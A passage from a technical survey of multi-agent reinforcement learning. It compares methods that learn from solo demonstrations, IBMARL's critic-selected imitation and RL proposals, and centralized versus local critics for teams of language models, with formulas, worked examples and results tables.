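In *Beyond Joint Demonstrations*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2024) go further and record each agent alone. Their method, PegMARL, uses demonstrations of individual tasks, such as walking to a goal or holding a door open. Adding another agent of a type already recorded requires no new demonstrations. But these demonstrations contain no cooperation and can conflict. In one example, two agents have to swap places around a dangerous area with a path on each side. An agent alone can take either path, so two agents that copy their demonstrations faithfully may meet head-on.

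PegMARL therefore also needs the task reward $r$. It adds a bonus from two local discriminators:

$$\hat r_i=r-\eta\,\bar D_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')\,\log\big(1-D_i(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

$D_i$ measures how closely the agent's action resembles the demonstrations, $\bar D_i$ does the same for the resulting change of state, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. If $D_i$ is 0.8, $\bar D_i$ is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the bonus is 0.072. If a teammate blocks the way and the agent stays where it is, $\bar D_i$ might fall to 0.1, which reduces the bonus to 0.008. The paper describes the incentive as negative for actions that depart from the demonstrations, but the bonus can't fall below zero under this formula.

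The second discriminator can detect a conflict only if the conflict changes the agent's own next state, as the visible collisions did in the coin game. The agents have to learn all other cooperation from the task reward.

In a gridworld where agents had to cross a room without stepping into lava, PegMARL learned faster than a version of DM² that was adapted to solo demonstrations and lacked the second discriminator. DM² learned more slowly as the number of agents grew. PegMARL also did well in StarCraft with joint demonstrations from experts that had trained in different teams. In a battle of five marines against six, these demonstrations reduced DM²'s win rate to nearly zero, while PegMARL learned only slightly more slowly than it did with experts that had trained together. Both methods used independent PPO in StarCraft, so a centralized critic cannot explain the difference.

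Yu and colleagues expect PegMARL to struggle with tasks that need continuous teamwork, such as lifting an object together. The two robots with the beam are an example, because neither can demonstrate its half alone.

Another way to supply the missing cooperation is to write it down. In Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Diffusion*, the designer provides a cost $J$ for the team's joint action, and the method combines it with separately trained policies $p_i$:

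$$\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(-J(s,\mathbf a)/\lambda\big)\prod_i p_i(a_i\mid s_i)$$

In the coin game, suppose each $p_i$ goes left half the time, and $J$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. With $\lambda=0.2$, the agents match 99.3% of the time and still use both sides equally often, which independent policies cannot do. However, one program has to sample all the actions jointly during operation. The solo demonstrations must also include every action the team will need, because $J$ can only reweight actions that already have some probability under the policies.

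### Two proposals from every agent

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, November 2026) introduces IBMARL, a method that starts from R2BC's policies and improves them with a known task reward. The agents need no central program after training.

IBMARL extends IBRL, a single-agent method introduced in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023). In IBRL, a robot has an imitation policy, which learns from demonstrations and then stays fixed, and a reinforcement learning (RL) policy, which keeps improving. Each proposes an action at every step, and the robot takes the one the critic scores higher. Early in training, the imitation policy can lead the robot to rewards that random exploration would almost never find.

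For a team of $N$ agents, IBMARL repeats these steps:

1. Each agent's imitation policy $\mu_i$ and RL policy $\pi_i$ propose an action from that agent's observation, with a little random noise.
2. The program forms every joint action that takes one proposal from each agent, which gives $2^N$ candidates.
3. Centralized critics score each candidate.
4. The program picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring high scores, and the team carries it out.
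5. The program stores the joint record, then trains the critics and the RL policies on random batches of stored records.

The score of a candidate $\mathbf a$, given all agents' observations $\mathbf o$, is

$$S(\mathbf o,\mathbf a)=\sum_i\min\big\{\bar Q_{i,1}(\mathbf o,\mathbf a),\;\bar Q_{i,2}(\mathbf o,\mathbf a)\big\}$$

Each agent has three critics. The program draws two at random, numbered 1 and 2 in the formula, and uses the lower estimate, because choosing the candidate with the highest estimate would otherwise tend to favor one whose value the critics overestimate. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to $\exp(S/\beta)$, with $\beta=0.05$. Hu and colleagues explain that some randomness can help because a program that always picks the highest value may never try a good action whose initial estimate is too low, and so may never correct the error.

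The same choice determines the critics' targets. At the next observations $\mathbf o'$, the program forms the candidates again, without noise, and selects one, $\mathbf a'^*$. Agent $i$'s critics then move towards

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\min\big\{\bar Q_{i,1}(\mathbf o',\mathbf a'^*),\;\bar Q_{i,2}(\mathbf o',\mathbf a'^*)\big\}$$

MADDPG's target would use only the RL policies' actions. The critics might then give a good first step a low value, because the half-trained RL policies would follow it with a bad one. IBMARL's target allows for the team using the imitation policies at the next step, so the critics can give the good first step a high value earlier in training.

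### The four candidates for two agents

With two agents there are four candidates. The table shows the selection step for the Climb Game and for an invented moment with the two robots and the beam.

| Agent 1's proposal | Agent 2's proposal | Climb Game reward | Score with the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 11 | 0.60 |
| Imitation | RL | 0 | 0.40 |
| RL | Imitation | 0 | 0.70 |
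| RL | RL | 5 | 0.55 |

In the Climb Game column, the demonstrator has taught both agents the first action, but both RL policies have settled on the third. Accurate centralized critics select the first action for both agents, which earns 11. Local critics would keep both agents on the third action, because an agent whose partner plays the third action earns 5 by playing it too and 0 by switching to the first.

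The equal-gradient result from Lyu and colleagues does not apply to this use of a centralized critic. Their proof covers critics that only weight each actor's updates, whereas these critics select a joint action for the team to carry out. The demonstrations are still essential, because the candidate worth 11 would not be in the table if no policy proposed the first action.

In the beam column, agent 1's RL policy has overtaken its imitation policy, but agent 2's has not. The program pairs agent 1's RL proposal with agent 2's imitation proposal, which scores 0.70, about 84% of the time. It picks both imitation proposals about 11% of the time, both RL proposals 4%, and the remaining pair 0.2%. If it could choose only between all imitation and all RL, the best score would be 0.60.

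### Why the timesteps must line up here

IBMARL uses the demonstrations in two ways that require different data. Training the imitation policies requires each agent's observations paired with that agent's actions. The critics also train on the demonstration episodes, which the program loads into the replay buffer before RL begins. Training the critics requires complete joint transitions $(\mathbf o,\mathbf a,\mathbf r,\mathbf o')$, where $\mathbf r$ contains every agent's reward.

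The parts of a joint transition must come from the same timestep because the reward and the next observations depend on every agent's action. Suppose both robots step left, pass the pillar and earn a reward of 1. If the program replaced B's action with one from another episode in which B stepped right, the critics would learn that A stepping left while B steps right earns 1. Shuffling did not harm the local discriminators in the coin game, but here the critics would learn false values from it.

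These records are aligned, but they are not joint expert samples because at each timestep only one agent's action comes from the demonstrator. The rest come from imitation policies that may still be poor. The critics can still learn from these records because training a critic requires the results of joint actions, whether or not an expert chose them. PegMARL's solo recordings could not be used to train these critics because they contain no teammates.

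### The gated penalty

During training, centralized critics choose between the proposals. After training, each agent has to act alone, so its RL policy must be good enough without the critics.

The usual MADDPG update does not ensure this. It moves an actor in the direction that raises the critic's value near the actor's current action. If the imitation action is far away and the values in between are low, the actor may never get there, even though the team keeps carrying out that action successfully. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the actors' loss:

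$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf o,\pi(\mathbf o))\big]+\alpha\hat Q\,\mathbb E\big[g(\mathbf o)\,\lVert\pi(\mathbf o)-\mu(\mathbf o)\rVert^2\big]$$

$$g(\mathbf o)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{S(\mathbf o,\mu(\mathbf o))-S(\mathbf o,\pi(\mathbf o))}{\beta_g}\right)$$

$Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of the agents' values, and $\hat Q$ is its average size, which lets one weight $\alpha$ work for tasks with different reward scales. The gate $g$ controls how strongly the penalty pulls the RL policies towards the imitation policies. It is 0.5 when the RL and imitation actions score equally, about 0.95 when the imitation actions score $3\beta_g$ higher, and about 0.05 when they score $3\beta_g$ lower. The pull therefore fades in situations where the RL policies overtake the imitation policies.

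The penalty can pull an actor towards an action that the selection step would reject, although the paper states that it never does. This can happen when the best candidate mixes imitation and RL actions, because the gate compares only all imitation with all RL. In the beam example, all imitation scores 0.60 and all RL scores 0.55, so the penalty pulls both robots towards imitation, even though the best candidate uses robot A's RL proposal. A separate gate for each agent might avoid this.

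### Results on four simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested IBMARL on versions of the four simulated tasks from the R2BC paper. In Navigation, each of three agents goes to its own goal. In Buzzwire, two agents guide a ball attached to both through a narrow corridor. In Balance, three agents lift a package on a beam, and in Transport, three push a package to a goal. The researchers made the rewards sparse in the first three tasks, so agents that explore at random learn little. Programs supplied the demonstrations, following R2BC's procedure.

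All the methods in the comparison had centralized critics. MADDPG used no demonstrations, while RLfD replayed demonstration records alongside new experience. RFT added a cloning penalty that faded on a fixed schedule. The table shows final results averaged over five training runs, with every agent acting alone. The Balance figures are success rates, and higher is better in every row.

| Task | Demonstrator | Imitation policy | MADDPG | RLfD | RFT | IBMARL |
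|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −17.9 | −48.7 | −43.9 | −19.6 | −35.0 | −20.9 |
| Buzzwire | −71.2 | −137.5 | −194.6 | −85.9 | −111.2 | −68.9 |
| Balance | 37.2% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.4% | 42.3% |
| Transport | 37.2 | 15.7 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 21.3 |

IBMARL's main advantage in Navigation was speed. Its agents overtook the imitation policy after a median of 47,000 environment steps, compared with 122,000 for RLfD and 198,000 for RFT, although RLfD ended training slightly ahead. In Buzzwire, IBMARL needed 104,000 steps, while RLfD and RFT each needed 296,000. IBMARL was the only method to overtake the imitation policy in Balance, after 2.33 million steps, and in Transport, after 2.63 million.

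IBMARL clearly outperformed the demonstrator in Balance, but its lead in Buzzwire was only about one and a half standard errors. Neither result shows that the agents became excellent, since the Balance demonstrator failed in 63% of episodes. In Transport, IBMARL did far worse than the demonstrator, which delivered the package in only 28% of episodes.

The researchers also removed parts of the method. "With selection" means that the critics could still choose between the proposals during the test.

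| Task | IBMARL | No penalty | No penalty, with selection | No mixed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −20.9 | −19.4 | −19.8 | −21.5 |
| Buzzwire | −68.9 | −111.6 | −81.6 | −71.2 |
| Balance | 42.3% | 33.3% | 34.7% | 42.2% |
| Transport | 21.3 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |

The Buzzwire row shows the problem the penalty is meant to solve. Without the penalty, the team did much better when the critics helped, although results varied widely between runs. With it, the agents scored −68.9 alone and −68.8 with the critics' selection, so they no longer needed the critics.

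Mixed candidates made a clear difference only in Transport. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy in that task was often right for some agents and wrong for others. In Balance, all three agents have to lift together, so the imitation proposals tend to be either all right or all wrong.

The experiments do not show how much the critics' centralized input contributes, because no version had local critics. IBMARL had three critics per agent while the baselines had one, so some of its lead may come from more reliable value estimates.

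### A person at the controls

One author then repeated the Buzzwire demonstrations with a gamepad, steering one agent while the other ran its current policy. This is a demanding test of the procedure because both agents pull on the same ball. The author recorded 24 episodes, twice as many as the scripted demonstrator had provided, but only 13 reached the goal. The resulting imitation policy scored −143.4, slightly below the −137.5 from scripted demonstrations.

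IBMARL overtook this policy after 123,000 steps on average, about as quickly as with scripted demonstrations. RFT needed 296,000 steps, and RLfD needed 286,000 but failed to overtake the policy in one of five runs.

| Demonstrations | RLfD | RFT | IBMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | −85.9 | −111.2 | −68.9 |
| Human | −132.9 | −109.4 | −87.7 |

The human demonstrations lowered IBMARL's performance by 19 points and RLfD's by 47, though RLfD's results varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute IBMARL's smaller drop to its critics, which can override an action proposed by imitation when they rate another action higher. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person's demonstrations on one task, and all five training runs used the same demonstrations.

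### What limits the size of the team

IBMARL was tested only in simulation, with teams of two or three agents. It also requires a known task reward, whereas MAGAIL and MA-DAAC learn from demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that a reward learned from human preferences could replace the known one, but they did not test this.

Collecting demonstrations would not be the biggest obstacle to larger teams. R2BC needed 30 to 50 episodes per agent, so ten different robots would need 300 to 500. Identical robots could need fewer because they could share a policy. Matsumoto and colleagues ran one policy on as many as 40 robots after about an hour of recording.

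The candidate set grows much faster, because each additional agent doubles it:

| Agents | Candidates per decision | Candidates per training batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 256 | 262,144 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 67 million |

The last column follows from the batch size of 1,024, because the program has to choose among the candidates for every record in the batch. Scoring every candidate would be impractical with MA-DAAC's largest team of 16 agents.

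Zhang and colleagues propose either scoring a random subset of the combinations or going through the agents one at a time, keeping whichever of each agent's proposals scores higher. The second option takes only about one comparison per agent, but it can miss the best combination. In the Climb Game, a search that starts with both RL proposals scores 5. Switching either agent to its imitation proposal lowers the score to 0, so the search stops at 5, even though switching both agents would raise the score to 11. A search that starts with both imitation proposals finds 11 immediately.

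## Teams of language models trained with a shared critic

IBMARL's agents had centralized critics, demonstrations and a task reward, so the results do not show how well the critics would work without demonstrations. Teams of language models offer a cleaner test because they learn to work together from a reward, without recordings of an expert team, although the models have already learned from a vast amount of human text.

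### Cooperation between language models as a Dec-POMDP

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, describe such a team as a Dec-POMDP. In one of their tasks, two models write a program together. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function, which can call the helper. The parts of the Dec-POMDP are:

- **Observation:** a prompt. Both models first receive the same problem with different instructions. If the program fails, the next prompt contains error messages and test results.
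- **Action:** a complete response of up to 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
- **History:** the model's own prompts and responses, as far back as its context window reaches.
- **State:** everything that affects the outcome, including what a user wants but has not said.
- **Reward:** one number for the whole team. It depends on how many tests the combined program passes and whether the main function makes real use of the helper.
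- **Horizon:** the maximum number of turns, which is two in this task.

Both models write at the same time and exchange no messages, so the second model has to call a helper function it has not read.

If a whole response counts as one action, an agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{1280}$ possible actions of 256 tokens. COMA's critic outputs a value for every action an agent could take, which is impossible with this many actions. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead use critics that estimate the value of a history, as MAPPO does.

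### How the critic's estimate reaches each token

The centralized critic is another language model, which reads every agent's history $\mathbf h$ during training and outputs a single number, $V(\mathbf h)$. After each turn, the program calculates the advantage $A$ as MAPPO does, from the reward and the change in the critic's estimate, and uses it to update every agent:

$$\nabla J_i\approx A\sum_{\mu}\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i^{\mu}\mid h_i,a_i^{<\mu})$$

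Here $a_i^{\mu}$ is the $\mu$-th token of agent $i$'s response, and $a_i^{<\mu}$ is the tokens before it. The sum appears because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program computes all these probabilities at once by running the finished response through the model again.

Suppose the first attempt earns no reward but needs only a small repair, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With $\gamma=1$, $A$ is 0.3, so both models become more likely to write every token of their responses. The first attempt gets credit before the program works, but every token of both responses gets the same 0.3, even if the helper was useless. This critic can reduce noise and connect early turns with later rewards, but it does not separate the agents' contributions as COMA's baseline does.

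After training, each model reads only its own history and writes its response.

### One critic, two critics or none

Liu, Chen and colleagues compare CoLLM-CC, which has one centralized critic, with CoLLM-DC, which has a local critic for each agent, and MAGRPO, which has no critic. MAGRPO comes from *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Liang and colleagues. It samples $K$ joint responses to the same history and compares the return from each with the average return.

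Training without a critic is now the default for single language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives the usual reason, that critics for language models are often expensive and unstable to train. But sampling becomes expensive over several turns, because each of the $K$ responses needs $K$ continuations of its own. A full episode with $n$ agents and $H$ turns takes

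$$\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

calls to the models. With two agents and $K=4$, that is 8 calls for one turn, 40 for two and 680 for four. A method with a critic can learn from a single continuation, which takes 8 calls for four turns.

The experiments covered five tasks, each with two agents of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In the writing tasks, the agents summarised online posts or expanded abstracts into introductions. In Minecraft, a block-building game, they wrote commands to build letters or a house, and had to fight off spiders while building the house. The table shows final scores averaged over five training runs. The coding score is the pass rate, and the building scores measure how much the result overlaps the target.

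| Task | Turns | Centralized critic | Local critics | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| Introductions | 1 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| Coding | 2 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| Letters | 4 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| House | 4 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 50.9 |

The three methods nearly tied on the writing tasks. Both agents receive the same post or abstract, so a local critic has almost all the information the centralized critic has. Liu, Chen and colleagues blame non-stationarity for less stable learning with local critics in the introductions task. This explanation seems doubtful, because both kinds of critic must adjust as the partner's policy changes, and their inputs barely differ.

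In coding, training with the centralized critic settled after about 2,000 timesteps, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO, but the final pass rates were almost equal. The common reward was therefore enough to teach these agents to divide the work without a critic.

Local critics did much worse in coding, and their results began to fluctuate late in training. One possible reason is that after the first turn a local critic does not receive the partner's code, so it has to predict the next result from its own agent's half and the test messages. This is more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that rewards are sparse because one wrong token can break a program, since the centralized critic had the same rewards.

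The centralized critic had its clearest advantage in building letters. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that non-stationarity builds up over four turns with local critics. For MAGRPO, they had to reduce $K$ to 2 because of the growing number of calls, and the smaller $K$ made learning slower and noisier. In building the house, the centralized critic led MAGRPO by only 1.8 points, although its agents also kept more of their health. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports a similar pattern for single models, where learned value functions clearly help on long reasoning tasks with sparse rewards.

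The test sets were tiny, with 16 coding problems and two targets for each building task. Each coding problem is worth 6.25 points, so the 16-point gap between centralized and local critics is a difference of two to three problems. The large gap in letter building was measured on only two targets.

The critics also made training slower. A coding run took 11.1 hours on one H200 processor with the centralized critic, 13.4 hours with local critics and 4.5 hours with no critic, although the three methods used similar numbers of samples.

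### Giving the agents and the critic a belief

A critic that reads long histories has to work out from the text what the situation is and what each agent knows. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, train a small separate network to do this. Their method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a belief, which is a list of numbers that the network updates every turn:

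$$(c_{i,t},\,z_{i,t+1})=f(x_{i,t},\,z_{i,t})$$

The input $x_{i,t}$ is a structured summary of what agent $i$ has observed or heard from its partner, such as a map with the known resources marked. The network's memory, $z$, carries information from one turn to the next, and $c_{i,t}$ is the belief. Each language model receives its own belief along with its text history. The centralized critic receives all the agents' beliefs instead of their histories.

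During training, the network also learns from two sets of labels. Task labels mark facts relevant to the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, and partner labels record what kind of action the partner took. The program creates both after each episode, using information about the environment that the agents could not observe. After training, the program discards the critic and the label predictions, but each agent keeps the network that produces its belief.

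The researchers tested BCMAAC on six tasks with pairs of four-billion-parameter models, which could exchange messages between turns:

- **Resources:** two Minecraft players collect materials, but each can extract only some kinds.
- **Bridge:** two Minecraft players build from opposite sides of a gap and have to find out which pillars are safe.
- **Two languages:** one agent searches English sources and the other Chinese ones.
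- **Two sources:** one agent reads passages and the other reads rows of a table.
- **Phone:** one agent can look up information on a simulated phone, and the other can change it.
- **Files:** one agent can read a file system, and the other can edit it.

The table compares BCMAAC with a single trained model and with an ordinary centralized critic. The paper calls this critic MAAC, which is also the name of Iqbal and Sha's attention method. Scores for the two search tasks measure how well answers match, and the other scores are success rates in percent.

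| Task | Turns | Single model | Centralized critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 4 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Bridge | 4 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Two languages | 2 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Two sources | 3 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Phone | 4 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Files | 4 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

BCMAAC did best on every task. Its largest gain over the ordinary critic was 18.3 points, on the phone task. Teams that relied on prompts alone never succeeded at either Minecraft task. On the two-language and file tasks, a single trained model beat the team trained with an ordinary centralized critic. In the file task, the editor can move or delete only files that the reader located in an earlier turn, so a single agent that can both read and edit saves time.

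Versions of BCMAAC with only one set of labels scored between the ordinary critic and the full method on all six tasks. Task labels helped more than partner labels on every task except the bridge, where partner labels helped more because the agents have to divide the construction.

Every version that used the belief gave it to both the critic and the agents, changing what each model receives when it acts, so these gains cannot be credited to a better critic. The labels also supplied hidden facts about the environment that the ordinary critic did not receive. BCMAAC therefore shows another way to use centralized information in training, by teaching each agent to predict what it cannot observe. The evidence is limited because the bridge results come from three test maps.

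Replacing the histories with beliefs can also make the critic wrong. If two histories lead to the same beliefs but different expected future rewards, the critic has to give them the same value, as a state-only critic does in Dec-Tiger. Chen, Liu and Amato prove that no information is lost if the beliefs contain everything relevant to future rewards, but a trained network may not produce such beliefs. They also prove that subtracting an estimate based on the beliefs does not bias the policy update. But their algorithm adds such an estimate for the next turn too, which the proof does not cover.

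### Running the alternative instead of predicting it

A team of language models can sometimes evaluate a message by trying alternatives and comparing the results, instead of relying on a critic's predictions. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that does this for teams whose members write in turn. C3 records everything the agents read and write. To evaluate a message, it returns to the point in the record where the message was written, samples several alternatives and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's score is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If three messages lead to average rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the first scores $0.9-0.45=0.45$.

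C3 serves the same purpose as COMA's baseline, but uses the results of actual runs. In a team where one agent plans and another writes the solution, the researchers ran each alternative message 16 times to get a reference ranking. C3's rankings from four runs per message had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. Rankings from a critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. Training the team with C3 gave a score 8.28 points higher than MAGRPO on a set of mathematics problems and used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

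CoLLM-CC's critic may still have been useful despite the low correlation. In a one-turn task, a critic only has to estimate the average reward, because the actual reward shows which response was better. Ranking responses correctly matters more in tasks with several turns, where the critic has to evaluate a response before the final result is known.

C3 must restore everything that affects the outcome, which may be impossible if the agents use a live website or deal with a person. It also needs many runs when a task involves many decisions. With eight runs per problem and five decisions, it can try fewer than two alternatives per decision on average.

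### The cost of reading every history

With language models, a centralized critic's input grows with every turn as well as with every agent. If each agent reads $p$ new tokens and writes $m$ tokens per turn, the joint history after $H$ turns with $N$ agents contains

$$L=NH(p+m)$$

tokens. The table assumes 500 tokens read and 250 written.

| Agents | 4 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
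| 4 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 16 | 48,000 | 240,000 |

The critic's computation can grow faster than its input because a standard language model compares each token with all earlier ones. Eight times as many agents therefore require about 64 times as many comparisons. If every agent also receives everyone else's responses, each response appears in $N$ histories, and this part of the critic's input grows with $N^2$. A single merged transcript would avoid the repetition. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025), the critic receives the team's full transcript during training, while each deployed agent receives a short extract.

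Local critics have shorter inputs than a centralized critic, but each needs its own model unless they share one. Training two agents on the coding task therefore used more memory with two local critics (126 gigabytes) than with one centralized critic (107 gigabytes). In a larger team, the joint history could become long enough that the centralized critic uses more memory.

Liu, Chen and colleagues limit each agent's stored history to its most recent $C$ tokens. A critic that reads the histories of all $N$ agents then processes at most $NC$ tokens, but it loses older information that may still matter. BCMAAC's critic receives one fixed-length belief per agent, so its input does not grow with the number of turns, but the designer has to create a structured summary and training labels for every new task.

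Neither comparison of critics used more than two agents. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20, using a centralized critic that writes feedback instead of estimating a number. The critic reads the whole episode once for each agent and describes how that agent helped or hurt the team. Other language models then use the feedback to rewrite the agent's instructions, while the agent's network stays the same. Adding agents makes the record of the episode longer, and the critic rereads it for each agent, so the number of tokens it reads grows roughly as $N^2$ for $N$ agents.

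In a game where a row of pistons has to move a ball, LangMARL scored 37.2 with 10 agents and 22.9 with 20, while the best competing method scored 33.5 and 14.3. Yao and colleagues did not test a critic that read only one agent's record, so the lead may come from the individual feedback rather than from the critic reading every agent's history.
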